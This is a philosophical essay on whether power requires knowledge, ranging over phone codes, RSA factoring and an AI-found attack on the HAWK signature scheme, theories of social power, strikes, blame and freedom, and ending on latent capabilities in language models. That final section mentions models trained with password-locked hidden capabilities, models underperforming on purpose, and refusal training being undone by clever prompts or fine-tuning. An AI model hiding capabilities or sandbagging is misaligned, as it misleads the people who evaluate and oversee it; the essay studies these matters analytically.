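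This is a limit of the logics of strategy, which treat an agent as knowing everything that follows from her information. A number's prime factors follow from the number, so by the strict definition, everyone who has read the public number, whether a codebreaker or a schoolchild, knows the primes and has the epistemic ability to break the key. The definition does still distinguish Ruth from the owner of the phone.

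Aaronson's 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* suggests that whether someone knows an answer depends partly on how much work it would take her to produce it. He compares 2^43,112,609 − 1, then the largest known prime, with the next prime. Each description picks out exactly one number, and there are procedures that would eventually find either. But people had a fast way to write out the digits of the first number and no comparably fast way to find the second, which helps explain why only the first counts as known.

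The factoring puzzle RSA-896 shows how much the method matters. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the 270-digit number and its two 135-digit prime factors. A schoolchild could in principle find the factors by dividing by 2, 3, 4 and so on. Even at a billion billion divisions a second, this would take more than 10^116 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Weis found them in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors. The job took about 30 processor-years, the equivalent of running about 1,100 processors for ten days.

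Cryptographers already describe security as an amount of work. RSA-260, another puzzle number factored that month, is 862 bits long. *New RSA number factored* puts the security of a key that size at 74 bits, the same as a secret key with 2^74 possible values. On that scale, Ruth's phone has about 20 bits of security if it accepts unlimited guesses.

Larger keys still seem safe. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) notes that US guidance from December 2026 still accepts keys of at least 3,072 bits, and takes this to suggest that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. But DeepMind's agents had found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys a month earlier, so the guidance is better evidence that the NSA knows of no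 practical attack on the larger keys.

None of this proves that a fast method of factoring is impossible, though mathematicians can sometimes prove that kind of impossibility. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes two proofs from November 2026 that a quantity called the permanent of a matrix has no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications. For factoring, "infeasible" still means only that nobody has published a fast enough method for ordinary computers.

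### Simple plans can be hard to find

Wojciech Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano proposed a different limit on what counts as ability. In the original logics of strategy, any winning plan counts, even one that gives separate instructions for billions of positions. For *natural strategic ability*, a plan has to be a list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that", and the player follows the first rule that applies. Longer conditions make a plan more complex, and a player has the ability at level *k* if some plan of complexity at most *k* guarantees the result. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) describes such plans as human-like decision rules.

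Limiting a plan's complexity is useful when people have to follow the plan themselves. If voters could check their votes only by following forty pages of instructions, it would be misleading to say that they were able to check them. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) cites work that applies the idea to voting protocols. Logicians can instead limit memory. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) notes that in many games a coalition has a winning strategy only if its members can remember some of what has happened.

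But a plan that is easy to follow can still be hard to find. "Type 220348" is about as simple as a plan can be, but Ruth doesn't know it's the right one. Computers struggle with this too. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, the practical bottleneck in testing for natural ability is searching through all the plans that are simple enough.

Measuring power by the best result an agent could attain runs into the same trouble. Suppose a machine pays £1,000,000 for the right six-digit code and nothing for a wrong one. Ruth can take £10 and leave, or she can enter codes. Let U(a, s) be what action a pays if the code is s, let c be the actual code, and let P(s) be how likely Ruth thinks each code is. Then:

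Best attainable result = maxₐ U(a, c)

Best result she can expect = maxₐ Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

The best result she can attain is £1,000,000, because one of her available actions is to type the right code. But if she can enter only one code, a guess is worth £1 on average, so she should take the £10. The table shows how her prospects change with more time or information, assuming that all the codes she can't rule out seem equally likely to her.

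| What Ruth has | Best plan she can identify | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One entry | Take the £10 | £10 |
| One hour of entries | Try 720 codes | £720 |
| One hour, and the news that the code is a date | Try 720 dates | About £19,700 |
| 58 days of entries | Try every code | £1,000,000 |
| One entry, and the code | Type the code | £1,000,000 |

The best attainable result is £1,000,000 in every row. By that measure, Ruth with a single blind guess is better placed than someone holding a cheque for £1,000. That ranking is absurd if we want to know who can pay the rent, but the measure is useful to the machine's owner, who needs to know the most he might have to pay out.

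### The weakness in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Such schemes are used to check that a message comes from its supposed sender. In 2026, the US standards agency NIST listed HAWK among nine schemes still under consideration after 18 months of evaluation (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The scheme had withstood two years of expert review. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000.

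For one small key size, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, and HAWK had no users to harm because nobody had deployed it. But did anyone have the power to exploit the weakness before July 2026?

The weakness had been there all along, so anyone with a suitable computer could in principle have typed in the attack program and run it against a small key. This is a generous sense of "can". In the same sense, anyone can write an article on how to cure AIDS, to use Eric Wiland's example. If power requires already knowing what to type, then apparently nobody had this power, unless someone had found the attack and kept it secret. The interesting question is whether anyone could have found the attack by looking.

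Matthew Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, gives some reason to think that power includes what an agent could find out. He says the attack on HAWK involves no fundamentally new mathematics and extends well-known "tools that were lying around". Earlier research had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would make an attack possible if someone could find it efficiently, but had not settled whether anyone could do so in HAWK. The experts therefore had the tools and a reason to look.

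The experts did review the scheme, however, and didn't find the attack in two years. A single failure proves little, since a good golfer can miss an easy putt, but two years of failures by the people best placed to succeed are stronger evidence that they couldn't find it. How strong depends on how many hours they spent looking, and they may have done little work on this particular weakness. Green thinks that too few people have worked on the mathematical problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

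The figures of 60 hours and $100,000 can also be misleading, because they come from a search that succeeded. Anthropic looked for attacks on other schemes too, and some of those searches produced only small improvements. Someone deciding beforehand whether to spend $100,000 on HAWK could not have known it would be enough. Even during the successful search, one of the model's worker agents dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

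Still, the model changed what people could do, even though HAWK itself stayed the same. The researcher was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Anthropic seems to have had the power to find the attack at roughly that price once it had the model, though it did not know this until it tried. There is no evidence that anyone could have done it so cheaply a few years earlier. After Anthropic published its demonstration code, other people could run the attack without repeating the search.

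### Power relative to a budget

These cases suggest defining power relative to a budget. An agent has the power to bring about a result within a given budget of time, information and computation if it would succeed with at least a stated probability when it tried with those resources. Ruth doesn't have the power to open the phone at any reasonable level of reliability if she has ten guesses and no clues, but she is certain to have it if she has 58 days and unlimited guesses. People who disagree about whether she "can" open it may have different budgets in mind.

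The budget needs to list time, information and computation separately, because more of one doesn't always make up for a lack of another. With unlimited computation, anyone could factor any RSA number. But a faster computer wouldn't help Ruth if the phone erased itself after ten wrong guesses, because she can't work out the missing digits from what she knows.

The budget should also cover checking the answer. Some answers are easy to check. When Ruth types the right code, the phone opens, and anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it. Others are harder. Anthropic's model took a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Until someone checks a proposed method, the agent may have found a way to get the result without knowing it.

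However, people often don't know what resources a search requires until somebody completes it. Success shows that the resources were sufficient, but they may also have been sufficient in a search that failed. Some successes also stay secret. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that officials confirmed a new discovery affecting encryption algorithms in use, but would not name the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat. Outsiders can't work out from this what resources the attack would require. An estimate of what an attacker can do should therefore state its date and the best method known at the time, and leave a margin for unpublished methods.

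Like the conditional analysis, the definition depends on what would happen if the agent tried, so it gives the wrong answer about the man with an aversion to red sweets. We can use a budget to work out what an agent would achieve by trying, but we must ask separately whether the agent is able to try.

The definition also leaves open which budget to use. A phone's designer should assume that a thief has months to spare and knows the owner's birthday. Someone deciding whether to blame Ruth should consider only what she could have found out with reasonable effort. The social worker couldn't have identified the child at risk in the hours she had, but her department and the government that funded it decided how many cases she carried. Scheall and Crutchfield conclude that if anyone failed in their obligations, it was the government.

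## Do theories of social power require the holder to know about it?

A prime minister can close a hospital without knowing how it is done, because she can give the order to officials who understand leases, redundancy terms and ambulance routes. Ruth, alone on a train with a locked phone, has nobody to give her the six digits she needs to unlock it. Much social power is like the prime minister's. It works through other people and what they know, so the person who holds it may not know how they produce the results. Theorists of social power disagree about whether someone can also hold it without knowing that she does.

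### Getting what one wants

In *Toward a theory of social power*, Goldman (1972) wanted a framework precise enough to investigate questions such as whether a "power elite" dominates a country. He defines power roughly as follows: a person has power over whether something happens when it would happen if she wanted it to and wouldn't if she wanted it not to.

Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, discusses a case that goes back to Goldman, in which a farmer has a machine that can make rain on a dry day but can't stop rain that is already coming. On a dry day, it will rain if she wants it to and stay dry if she doesn't, so she has power over the rain. But if she inherited the machine and thinks it is a broken grain dryer, it will stay dry even when she wants rain, so by the same test she lacks the power.

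Wanting is also different from trying. Dotty wants to leave her room and would leave if she tried, but she stays because she wrongly believes the door is locked.

To apply a test based on wants, we first have to decide what the person believes in the imagined situation. If Ruth, Dotty and the farmer keep their actual beliefs, none of them has power. If they know whatever they need to know, they all have power, but so does any burglar in front of a safe, since he would know the combination. If they keep their actual beliefs but we suppose that each of them tries, only Dotty succeeds. The test alone doesn't specify which of these situations to imagine, so it can't settle how ignorance affects power.

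Peter Morriss avoids having to choose by recognising two kinds of ability, one that requires the agent to know what to do and one that doesn't. Ruth has only the second kind. Morriss also uses the word "ableness" for what a person can do in her actual circumstances, but this concerns opportunity, which Ruth already has because the phone is in her hand.

*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) describes a dispute about voting power in which the game theorists Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argue that power is an ability to affect outcomes, and so depends on the rules of a game and not on the players' preferences. On this view, a committee member's vote gives her the same power whether or not she cares about the issue. It seems to follow that she would have the same power if she had forgotten she was entitled to vote. But the rules of a game can also determine what the players see, as in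 poker, so a theory that excludes preferences may still have to account for what players don't know.

### Deliberate control

Lukes and Haglund (2005) explain in *Power and Luck* that the political scientist Keith Dowding calls a person's ability to produce an outcome, or help produce it, "outcome power". He defines "social power" as the ability to do this by deliberately changing other people's incentives. Since only social power has to be deliberate, Ruth might have outcome power over the phone even though she doesn't know the code.

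Dowding builds on the work of Brian Barry, who measures a person's luck by her chance of getting what she wants without trying, and her decisiveness by how much trying would add to that chance. Trying adds one chance in 100,000 for Ruth and turns no chance into certainty for Dotty. The two women's beliefs about their chances matter only by affecting what they would do if they tried. Dowding's own measure is how likely a person would be to get what she wants if she acted, when other people's preferences vary and everything else, including what she knows, stays the same.

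The word "deliberately" matters more when the power is over another person. Suppose Ines manages a hotel that buys nearly all its bread from one small bakery. The bakery would close if she changed supplier, but she doesn't know this. She thinks the baker delivers at five in the morning because he is kind, but he does it because he is terrified of losing her business.

Ines isn't deliberately changing the baker's incentives. Dowding says that people who get what they want without having to act are lucky, and "systematically lucky" if they owe this to their place in society. But he also suggests that the powerful, unlike the merely lucky, can respond when someone challenges their interests. If the baker began delivering at nine, Ines could complain or threaten to go elsewhere, and he would be back at five the next day. She would pass this test as long as she knew how to complain, even if she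 never learned how much he depended on her.

In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert also ties power to the will, defining an agent's power over an outcome as the extent to which the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. He wants the concept to be broad enough to leave room for debate about how power works, but also to help people decide what to do, so he focuses on holders who can act intentionally.

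Power comes in degrees on this definition, so Ruth has a tiny amount of it. She can keep the phone shut by handing it in, but she can do very little to get it open. Dotty can determine whether she leaves, as long as her mistake doesn't prevent her from choosing to turn the handle.

Gilabert adds in a note that the holder's choices need not be conscious, so people can wield power unconsciously. This covers a meeting chair who always calls on her friends first without noticing, because she still chooses who speaks. The note doesn't cover Ruth, whose problem isn't inattention.

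He also lists knowledge, along with prestige, money and weapons, among the resources that enable an agent to exercise power. That leaves it unclear whether an agent who lacks the knowledge has no power or merely can't use it. An army with no ammunition has surely lost some of its power, but it is harder to say this of an army whose ammunition is in a shed down the road. Similarly, Ruth's ignorance matters less if the phone's owner is standing next to her.

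### Power that the holder does not notice

The sociologist Steven Lukes argues that requiring deliberate action leaves out much of the power that most needs explaining. In a later exchange with Dowding, he writes that power can be "inaccessible to agents and observers alike". Lukes and Haglund give the example of investors whose decisions put people they have never heard of out of work. The investors didn't know about these effects, so they can't have intended them, but Lukes and Haglund resist the conclusion that the effects were beyond the investors' power.

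Suppose an investor moves her savings to a different fund, and a mill closes in a town she knows nothing about. If she had left the money where it was, the mill would have stayed open. So whether it closed depended on what she did, but not on what she wanted. Even if she had tried to save it, she wouldn't have known that leaving her savings alone would do so. In the terms used for Ruth, she had the causal ability to keep the mill open but not the epistemic ability. Dowding could accept this, because outcome power in his sense doesn't have to be deliberate either.

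Failures to act raise a further difficulty, because there are countless things a person doesn't do. Lukes and Haglund count a failure to act as an exercise of power only if the action was feasible and the person could be held responsible for not taking it. Ignorance might then excuse her, so that her inaction wouldn't count as power. But this makes it circular to argue that she is responsible *because* she had the power, since we would first have to decide whether she was responsible.

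Abizadeh defends a kind of power that doesn't require the holder to do anything. He imagines a prophet so charismatic that her admirers serve her every wish before she is conscious of it. They take joy in serving her and expect no reward. They pick up what she wants from things like her unconscious demeanour, so one of them might bring her water before she notices that she is thirsty.

He sets three tests for ordinary power, which people exercise by acting. The agent must favour the outcome, her intentional actions must bring it about, and her favouring it must help explain what she intends when she acts. The prophet's power, which he calls "elicitory", has to pass only the first, which he calls the welcome test. She has the power to obtain something if she would get it were she to favour it. She doesn't have to know how her followers find water, or that they have gone to look for it.

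Another of his examples is a mafia godfather whose men kill a police officer he has never heard of, because they can tell that he would want the officer dead if he knew about the case the officer was building. In one version, they kill the officer because they expect the godfather to punish them otherwise. Abizadeh points out that the godfather would have the same power if he couldn't punish anyone, as long as his men believed he could. So his power may depend on his men's beliefs, even false ones, rather than on what he knows.

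Barry and Dowding would say that people who get what they want without acting are lucky rather than powerful. Abizadeh replies by separating power from merely benefiting. If a neighbour splashes water on your parched garden, you benefit, but she would have done it whatever you wanted. A reliable supply of clean water also benefits you without giving you power, because the pipes would still deliver water if you came to prefer kombucha. The prophet does have power, because if she wanted wine, her followers would bring it. By this test, Ines has power over the baker if he would notice and adapt when her wishes changed.

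This is a good answer for the prophet, but it is less convincing for another of his examples, a small businessman who can't move his firm because of family responsibilities. The government keeps taxes low because it fears that other firms will leave. Abizadeh thinks this businessman has power too, because if business owners came to prefer higher taxes and better schools, he would share their preference and the government would follow it. But if he alone changed his mind, taxes would stay where they were. He seems to be in the same position as Mexico in Barry's example. Barry denies that Mexico is more powerful than Costa Rica just because its interests more often match those of the United States.

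The prophet shows that people can have power without noticing it, but not that Ruth can open the phone. Even if Ruth wanted it open, it would stay shut, because she has no followers to supply the code. Dotty seems to fail the welcome test too, since she already favours leaving and hasn't left. She passes only if "favouring" an outcome includes trying to get it. So a theory that readily attributes power to people who don't notice they have it may not attribute power to someone who has wrongly given up.

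### A strike that would succeed

A cannery employs 100 people. If at least 80 of them stay off work for the right week, the owner will raise everyone's pay, because he can't fill his largest order without them. All 100 want the raise, but they all keep going to work. There are several things they might not know.

The workers may not know when to strike. Suppose they would all walk out together, but the order is due in only one week of the year and they do not know which. They have saved enough to stay out for one week. If they pick a week at random, they have one chance in 52 of winning.

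Or they may know the week but not know what the others would do. Suppose each of them would stay out if she expected at least 79 others to do the same, but each thinks that only about 30 would. Then nobody stays out, which is reasonable given what each of them believes. A show of hands in the canteen would help, but it has to be public, because each of them needs to know that the others have seen it too. Telling them that a strike of 80 would succeed wouldn't help, because they already know that.

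Finally, they may know the week and trust one another to join, but wrongly believe that the owner has replacements waiting.

| What the workers don't know | What would happen if they all struck in the week they chose | What they need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Which week the order is due | They would probably fail | The date |
| That the others would join | They would win | That enough of them are willing |
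| That the owner has no replacements | They would win | That he can't replace them |

If power means getting what one wants, the workers lack it in all of these cases, because they want the raise and aren't getting it. That is hard to accept when their only mistake is about the replacements. Barry and Dowding instead ask what would happen if the workers acted. The workers would have about a 2% chance of success when they don't know the week, and would be certain to succeed when they are wrong about the replacements. Morriss can say that in each case they have the kind of ability that doesn't require knowledge and lack the kind that does. This is true, but it doesn't show how much closer they are to winning in some cases than in others.

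On Gilabert's account, the workers who are wrong only about the replacements can voluntarily determine whether they get the raise, while the ones who don't know the week can barely do so. Those who don't know about one another are harder to classify, because it isn't obvious that they are an agent. Gilabert allows groups such as unions and armies to have power, but 100 people who have never discussed a strike have no way of deciding to hold one. He says that a worker's bargaining power "shoots up" when she is part of a union. This may be partly because a union lets its members find out what the others will do.

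A worker might also think it makes no difference whether she joins. If all 100 stay out, she is right that the strike would succeed without her, but Abizadeh denies that she therefore has no power. He imagines three people pushing a car over a cliff when any two would be strong enough. No single push is necessary or enough on its own, but each helps to cause the fall because it is needed to complete some pair that is enough. In the same way, each striker is needed to complete some group of 80. Kolodny (2023) reports in *Partners and Patients* that Abizadeh understands social power as a capacity to bring things about with the assistance of particular people. The worker therefore has power only with the help of 79 others. If she doesn't know that they would help, she is unaware of something her power depends on.

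Dowding and Lukes disagree most sharply about why the workers are ignorant. Dowding warns against the "blame fallacy" of assuming that if some people are powerless, somebody powerful must be stopping them. Groups often fail to act together simply because organising is hard. Lukes and Haglund answer that the powerful can make organising harder, sometimes without planning to. They point to weak legal protection for American workers who try to form unions, and to President Reagan's breaking of the air traffic controllers' strike in the early 1980s. In the American South, racist attitudes kept white strikers from joining Black workers against mining companies.

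The cannery workers may not know about one another because the owner sacks anyone who mentions a strike, or just because they work different shifts and never meet. The owner has exercised power over them only if he contributed to their ignorance. But in both cases the workers are equally close to winning and need the same information, so the cause of their ignorance doesn't settle whether they have power themselves.

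*Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* describes the power of dominated people to resist as an ability to "consciously act" for the results they want, but it allows that those who dominate them may do so unintentionally. So the owner could have power over the workers without noticing it, whereas the workers would have to become aware of theirs. This fits the work of union organisers, who often begin by persuading people that they can win. It fits less well with an owner who forbids meetings in the canteen, because he may well think the workers are already dangerous to him.

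An outsider who says that the workers have a power they don't recognise needs evidence that a strike would succeed. It isn't enough that they haven't tried, because workers who really are weak don't strike either. Dowding discusses the citizens of Gary, Indiana, where US Steel was both the main employer and the main polluter. They may have felt that they would lose jobs if they demanded cleaner air, and they might have been right if Gary had acted alone. They needed nationwide pollution controls rather than more confidence. At the cannery, we would want to know whether the owner really has replacements and how long he could do without the order. Lukes and Haglund accept that anyone who claims that hidden power is at work has to show that it is.

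### Planning, blaming and judging a society

Morriss held that people need a concept of power for practical planning, assigning responsibility and judging societies. Planning alone seems to need more than one sense of power, so the three purposes probably don't each correspond to a single sense.

When the cannery workers make their own plans, they can use only what they know or can find out. The owner, like the designer of a phone, should also allow for what the workers might plausibly learn, since one careless clerk could reveal the date.

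Abizadeh adds that it can be useful to influence people whose power doesn't depend on their own actions. A candle merchant who wants the prophet's followers to buy his candles only has to know about her power and get her to like candles. She doesn't have to recommend them, realise that her followers will notice, or know about her power herself.

Judging a society requires considering both causal and epistemic ability. Suppose one government abolishes the right to strike, and another keeps the right but stops anyone from finding out about it. If we count only what people know how to do, both groups of workers are equally powerless, but if we ignore knowledge, the second government has taken nothing from its workers. The second government's workers are badly off, but an accurate leaflet could give them what the first government's workers could get only through a change in the law.

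Some social arrangements benefit people who don't know about them. Abizadeh mentions a norm that bystanders should help anyone in danger. Under such a norm, a stranger who faints in the street gets help even if she has never heard of it. A tenant who has never heard of a rent scheme gets nothing if she has to apply, but she would get the money if the council paid it automatically. By Abizadeh's test, though, the automatic payment might be a benefit rather than a power, since she would get it whether or not she wanted it. A society that cares about its less informed members may therefore have reason to provide some benefits automatically, even if that doesn't make anyone more powerful.

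### Ignorance as an excuse

Someone who didn't know what she was doing may have an excuse and still have had the power to do it, though people often infer "she couldn't have" from "she didn't know". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describes a case in which John presses a button on a wall. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John plausibly has to be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and his alternatives. If he thought the button worked the lights, he may well be blameless, but he was still able to make Mary fall, because he did.

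So at least some ignorance excuses people without removing their causal ability, which may be why we wouldn't blame Ruth if opening the phone would have prevented a tragedy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists several beliefs that blame might require, including the belief that there is an alternative and a belief about how to carry it out. Dotty doesn't believe she has an alternative. If someone outside her room were calling for help, she could say that she thought she was locked in. Ruth lacks only the belief about how to carry out the alternative.

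Some philosophers would reject this explanation because they think blame requires a kind of control that ignorance removes. Neil Levy argues that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they can do by explicit reasoning, and that nobody can reason from facts she isn't aware of. On his view, John lacked the kind of control over Mary's fall that blame requires. Levy and a defender of the simpler explanation can agree that John isn't to blame and still disagree about what he was able to do, so we can't infer from their agreement whether power requires knowledge.

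Ignorance is a poor excuse when a person is to blame for it. A pilot who takes off without releasing the gust lock, which holds the plane's control surfaces still on the ground, can't plead that she didn't know it was engaged if she culpably failed to check. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Levy, Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman think we can blame her for that failure only if we can trace it back to something she did while consciously believing it was wrong. If she skipped the check because she forgot it, we have to ask why she forgot, and so on. Levy and Zimmerman think such conscious wrongdoing is rare, which means that people are to blame much less often than we suppose.

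Other philosophers say that a person can be to blame if she was capable of realising that she was doing wrong. The difference matters for the city officials who never notice the housing problems they could fix. If blame must trace back to a conscious wrong, they are to blame only if at some point they knew they ought to look and didn't. If being capable of noticing is enough, a long career of not noticing may make them more blameworthy. The second view is closer to Lukes's complaint about such officials, though he can call them powerful without settling how much to blame them.

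Abizadeh thinks we also blame people for things they didn't choose, as when we resent a friend for regularly forgetting a special occasion. He takes this as a reason not to restrict power to what people do intentionally. But he accepts that ignorance can be an excuse, and he distinguishes several ways of holding someone responsible. Suppose the prophet's followers rob a shop because they sense she would like a necklace in the window. She didn't choose this, so on his view it may be wrong for the state to punish her. Once she finds out, it seems fair to ask her to tell them to stop. She had the power before she knew about it, but this duty seems to begin when she learns what they have done.

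### Being free without knowing it

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that other people make someone unfree to do something by preventing her from doing it. Kramer adds that a person is free to do whatever she is able to do. Nobody has locked Dotty's door, so on this view she is free to leave, whatever she believes.

Suppose a jailer lies to a prisoner that her unlocked door is locked. The lie may keep her in the room as effectively as a lock would. But if she learned the truth, she could say that she had been free to go all along and that he had tricked her. We can condemn the jailer for deceiving her without saying that he took away her freedom to leave. He took away her chance to make good use of that freedom, which may be just as bad for her.

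This is much harder to say about ignorance like Ruth's. Suppose a prisoner is locked in a cell with a keypad on the inside. She can reach every key, and the right six digits will open the door, but she doesn't know them and the keypad shuts down after ten wrong attempts. If being able to leave only required causal ability, she would be able to leave, and so by Kramer's principle she would be free to. That can't be right, since her jailers are using her ignorance to keep her there.

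A defender of the view could reply that "able" needs a stricter sense here, one that requires the prisoner to be able to leave with some reliability. Or he could say that the jailers prevent her from leaving by choosing a code and keeping it from her, just as they would by using an ordinary lock. The stricter sense of "able" also covers ignorance that nobody arranged. Someone lost in a cave where only one of a thousand passages leads out may be no more able to leave than the prisoner, although nobody has made that person unfree.

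## Do trained models have capabilities that nobody has yet drawn out?

A language model is a little like the keypad in the prisoner's cell. The model responds to any text, and people have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. Some of the untried ones might get it to do things nobody has seen it do.

The core of the model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The model takes in text divided into short pieces called tokens, and uses the parameters to score every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The same parameters can therefore produce very different answers depending on the prompt, the sampling procedure, and whether the model has tools such as a calculator. Further training, known as fine-tuning, changes the parameters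 themselves.

Researchers call a capability latent if a model would show it under suitable conditions but hasn't shown it under the conditions tried so far. Bringing it out is called elicitation. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have done this in numerous cases, sometimes long after a model's release. But calling these capabilities "latent" assumes that the model had them before anyone found the right prompt.

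### When can a model add?

Whether trained models have capabilities that nobody has yet drawn out depends on what it means to say that a model can do something. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, think that people who build and test models mostly rely on a version of the possibility analysis. On this view, a model can do something if and only if there is some set of conditions under which it reliably does it. The conditions include the prompt and the sampling procedure, so a model that fails with one prompt may still have the capability.

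The word "reliably" is there because of models like UNIFORM, a hypothetical model which Harding and Sharadin invented. UNIFORM ignores its prompt and picks every token at random. It might write anything that a real model has written, so if one possible success were enough for a capability, UNIFORM would be able to prove theorems and write malware. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular 100-token proof is about one in 10^470. Harding and Sharadin think UNIFORM has hardly any capabilities.

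The reliability condition excludes UNIFORM, barring an extremely unlikely run of luck. It doesn't exclude a model that gets the right answers without performing the task. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever she asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly outputs 57, but it hasn't added the numbers. It also hasn't added them if she instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and it happens to output 57. A tester could make the copying reliable by working out each sum himself and putting the answer in the prompt.

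Real models sometimes succeed in similar ways. Harding and Sharadin cite research from 2019 on BERT, an older language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It largely used crude rules, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words, and it did worse on questions that broke those rules. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its score was a poor measure of its causal reasoning.

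Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition modelled on the conditional analysis of what people can do. On their account, a model can do X if and only if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries" to. They say a model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, but they don't claim that models really try.

Researchers test whether a model is adding by changing the input in two ways. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus". A model told to output 57 fails the first test because its answer doesn't change. A model that produces random numbers fails the second because its answer changes when only the wording does. To catch a tester who puts the answer in the prompt, we have to change the sum but leave the supplied answer as it is. If he updated that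 answer each time, a model that only copies would pass.

To evaluate a model, Harding and Sharadin would ask it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail this test, and see how often the rest are right. Refusals then don't count as failures. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, but cleverly worded prompts and a little further training can undo this. Harding and Sharadin conclude that such training mostly changes how often a model tries, not whether it would succeed.

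They admit that a test based only on behaviour can't separate two capabilities that always produce the same outputs, such as understanding a language and tracking which words go together. In translation, nearly any change to the input changes the correct output, so there may be no irrelevant changes to try. They also say it is unclear how far a tester has to reword a question before a memorised answer stops helping. If a model tries on only a few questions, its success on those is weak evidence.

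Their account also has trouble with a model that would not try to write hate speech whatever the prompt. Such a model seems to have lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Lehrer's man and the red sweets present the same problem. Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing Mandelkern and colleagues' idea of an available action, and counting an action as available to a model to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. Availability then comes in degrees, and a right answer that a model gives once in a hundred attempts is only slightly available to it.

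### Giving the answer away

The test for copying detects a prompt that contains the answer, but many prompts help in other ways, so we can also ask how much information a prompt supplies about the answer. Ruth's code carries about 20 bits, and a prompt that includes the code supplies all of them. An instruction to reason in steps supplies none, because it would suit any other code just as well. If a model does better at long sums after that instruction, it must have worked out the extra answers itself.

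Choosing a general instruction by its test score can still leak a little information about the answers. On a test of 200 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random gets about 50 right. If a tester tries 1,000 different instructions on that model and reports only the best score, it will probably be about 70, even though none of the instructions helped. But picking one instruction out of 1,000 conveys at most about 10 bits of information, and the full set of answers contains 400, so a score of 150 would need another explanation.

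Information supplies a capability only if it is about the answer. Hofstätter and colleagues train models with hidden capabilities that a password reveals, to test whether other elicitation methods can find them. A password of eight random letters carries about 38 bits, nearly twice as many as Ruth's code, but it doesn't help anyone answer a chemistry question. If a model answers such questions only after it receives the password, the password has revealed a capability rather than supplied one. Models may also underperform deliberately, which is another reason not to treat failure as proof of inability.

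We also have to measure the information we give a model against what it would produce on its own, not against what follows logically from the question. An RSA number's prime factors follow logically from the number, but telling a model one of them gives it hundreds of bits of information if it can't factor the number itself.

A hint of only a few bits can determine whether a model solves a problem. If one of sixteen standard techniques will solve it, naming the right one supplies four bits. The model could do without the hint by trying all sixteen, if it could tell when one had worked. UNIFORM would need roughly 1,500 bits to write its 100-token proof, and a model could never make up for that many by trying every possibility.

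A model with a calculator may multiply twenty-digit numbers perfectly, but the calculator does the multiplying. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture, and treat most of what surrounds it as conditions under which it operates. They think that very elaborate surroundings make a new model, but accept that the boundary is largely a convention. Here it is simplest to say that the model and the calculator together can multiply these numbers, and that the model can use a calculator.

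### How much does fine-tuning teach?

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so Harding and Sharadin count the result as a new model. The new model's success therefore doesn't directly show what the old one could do. They suggest that it is indirect evidence if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns. Just before the model trains on each example, they work out how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's own predictions. An answer to which the model gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and an answer to which it gives one in a thousand costs about ten. They add up these costs and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

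EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L

EDL is the excess description length, ℓᵢ is the code length of answer i under the model just before it trains on that answer, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average code length for a new answer.

Suppose two models start at 4 bits per answer and both reach 0.1 by the end of 100 examples. One drops to 0.1 after a single example, so its total is 4 + 99 × 0.1 = 13.9 bits. Subtracting the total at the final rate, 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits, leaves 3.9. The other improves steadily over all 100 examples, so its total is about 205 bits, and the same subtraction leaves 195. The second model therefore took in fifty times as much information to reach the same performance.

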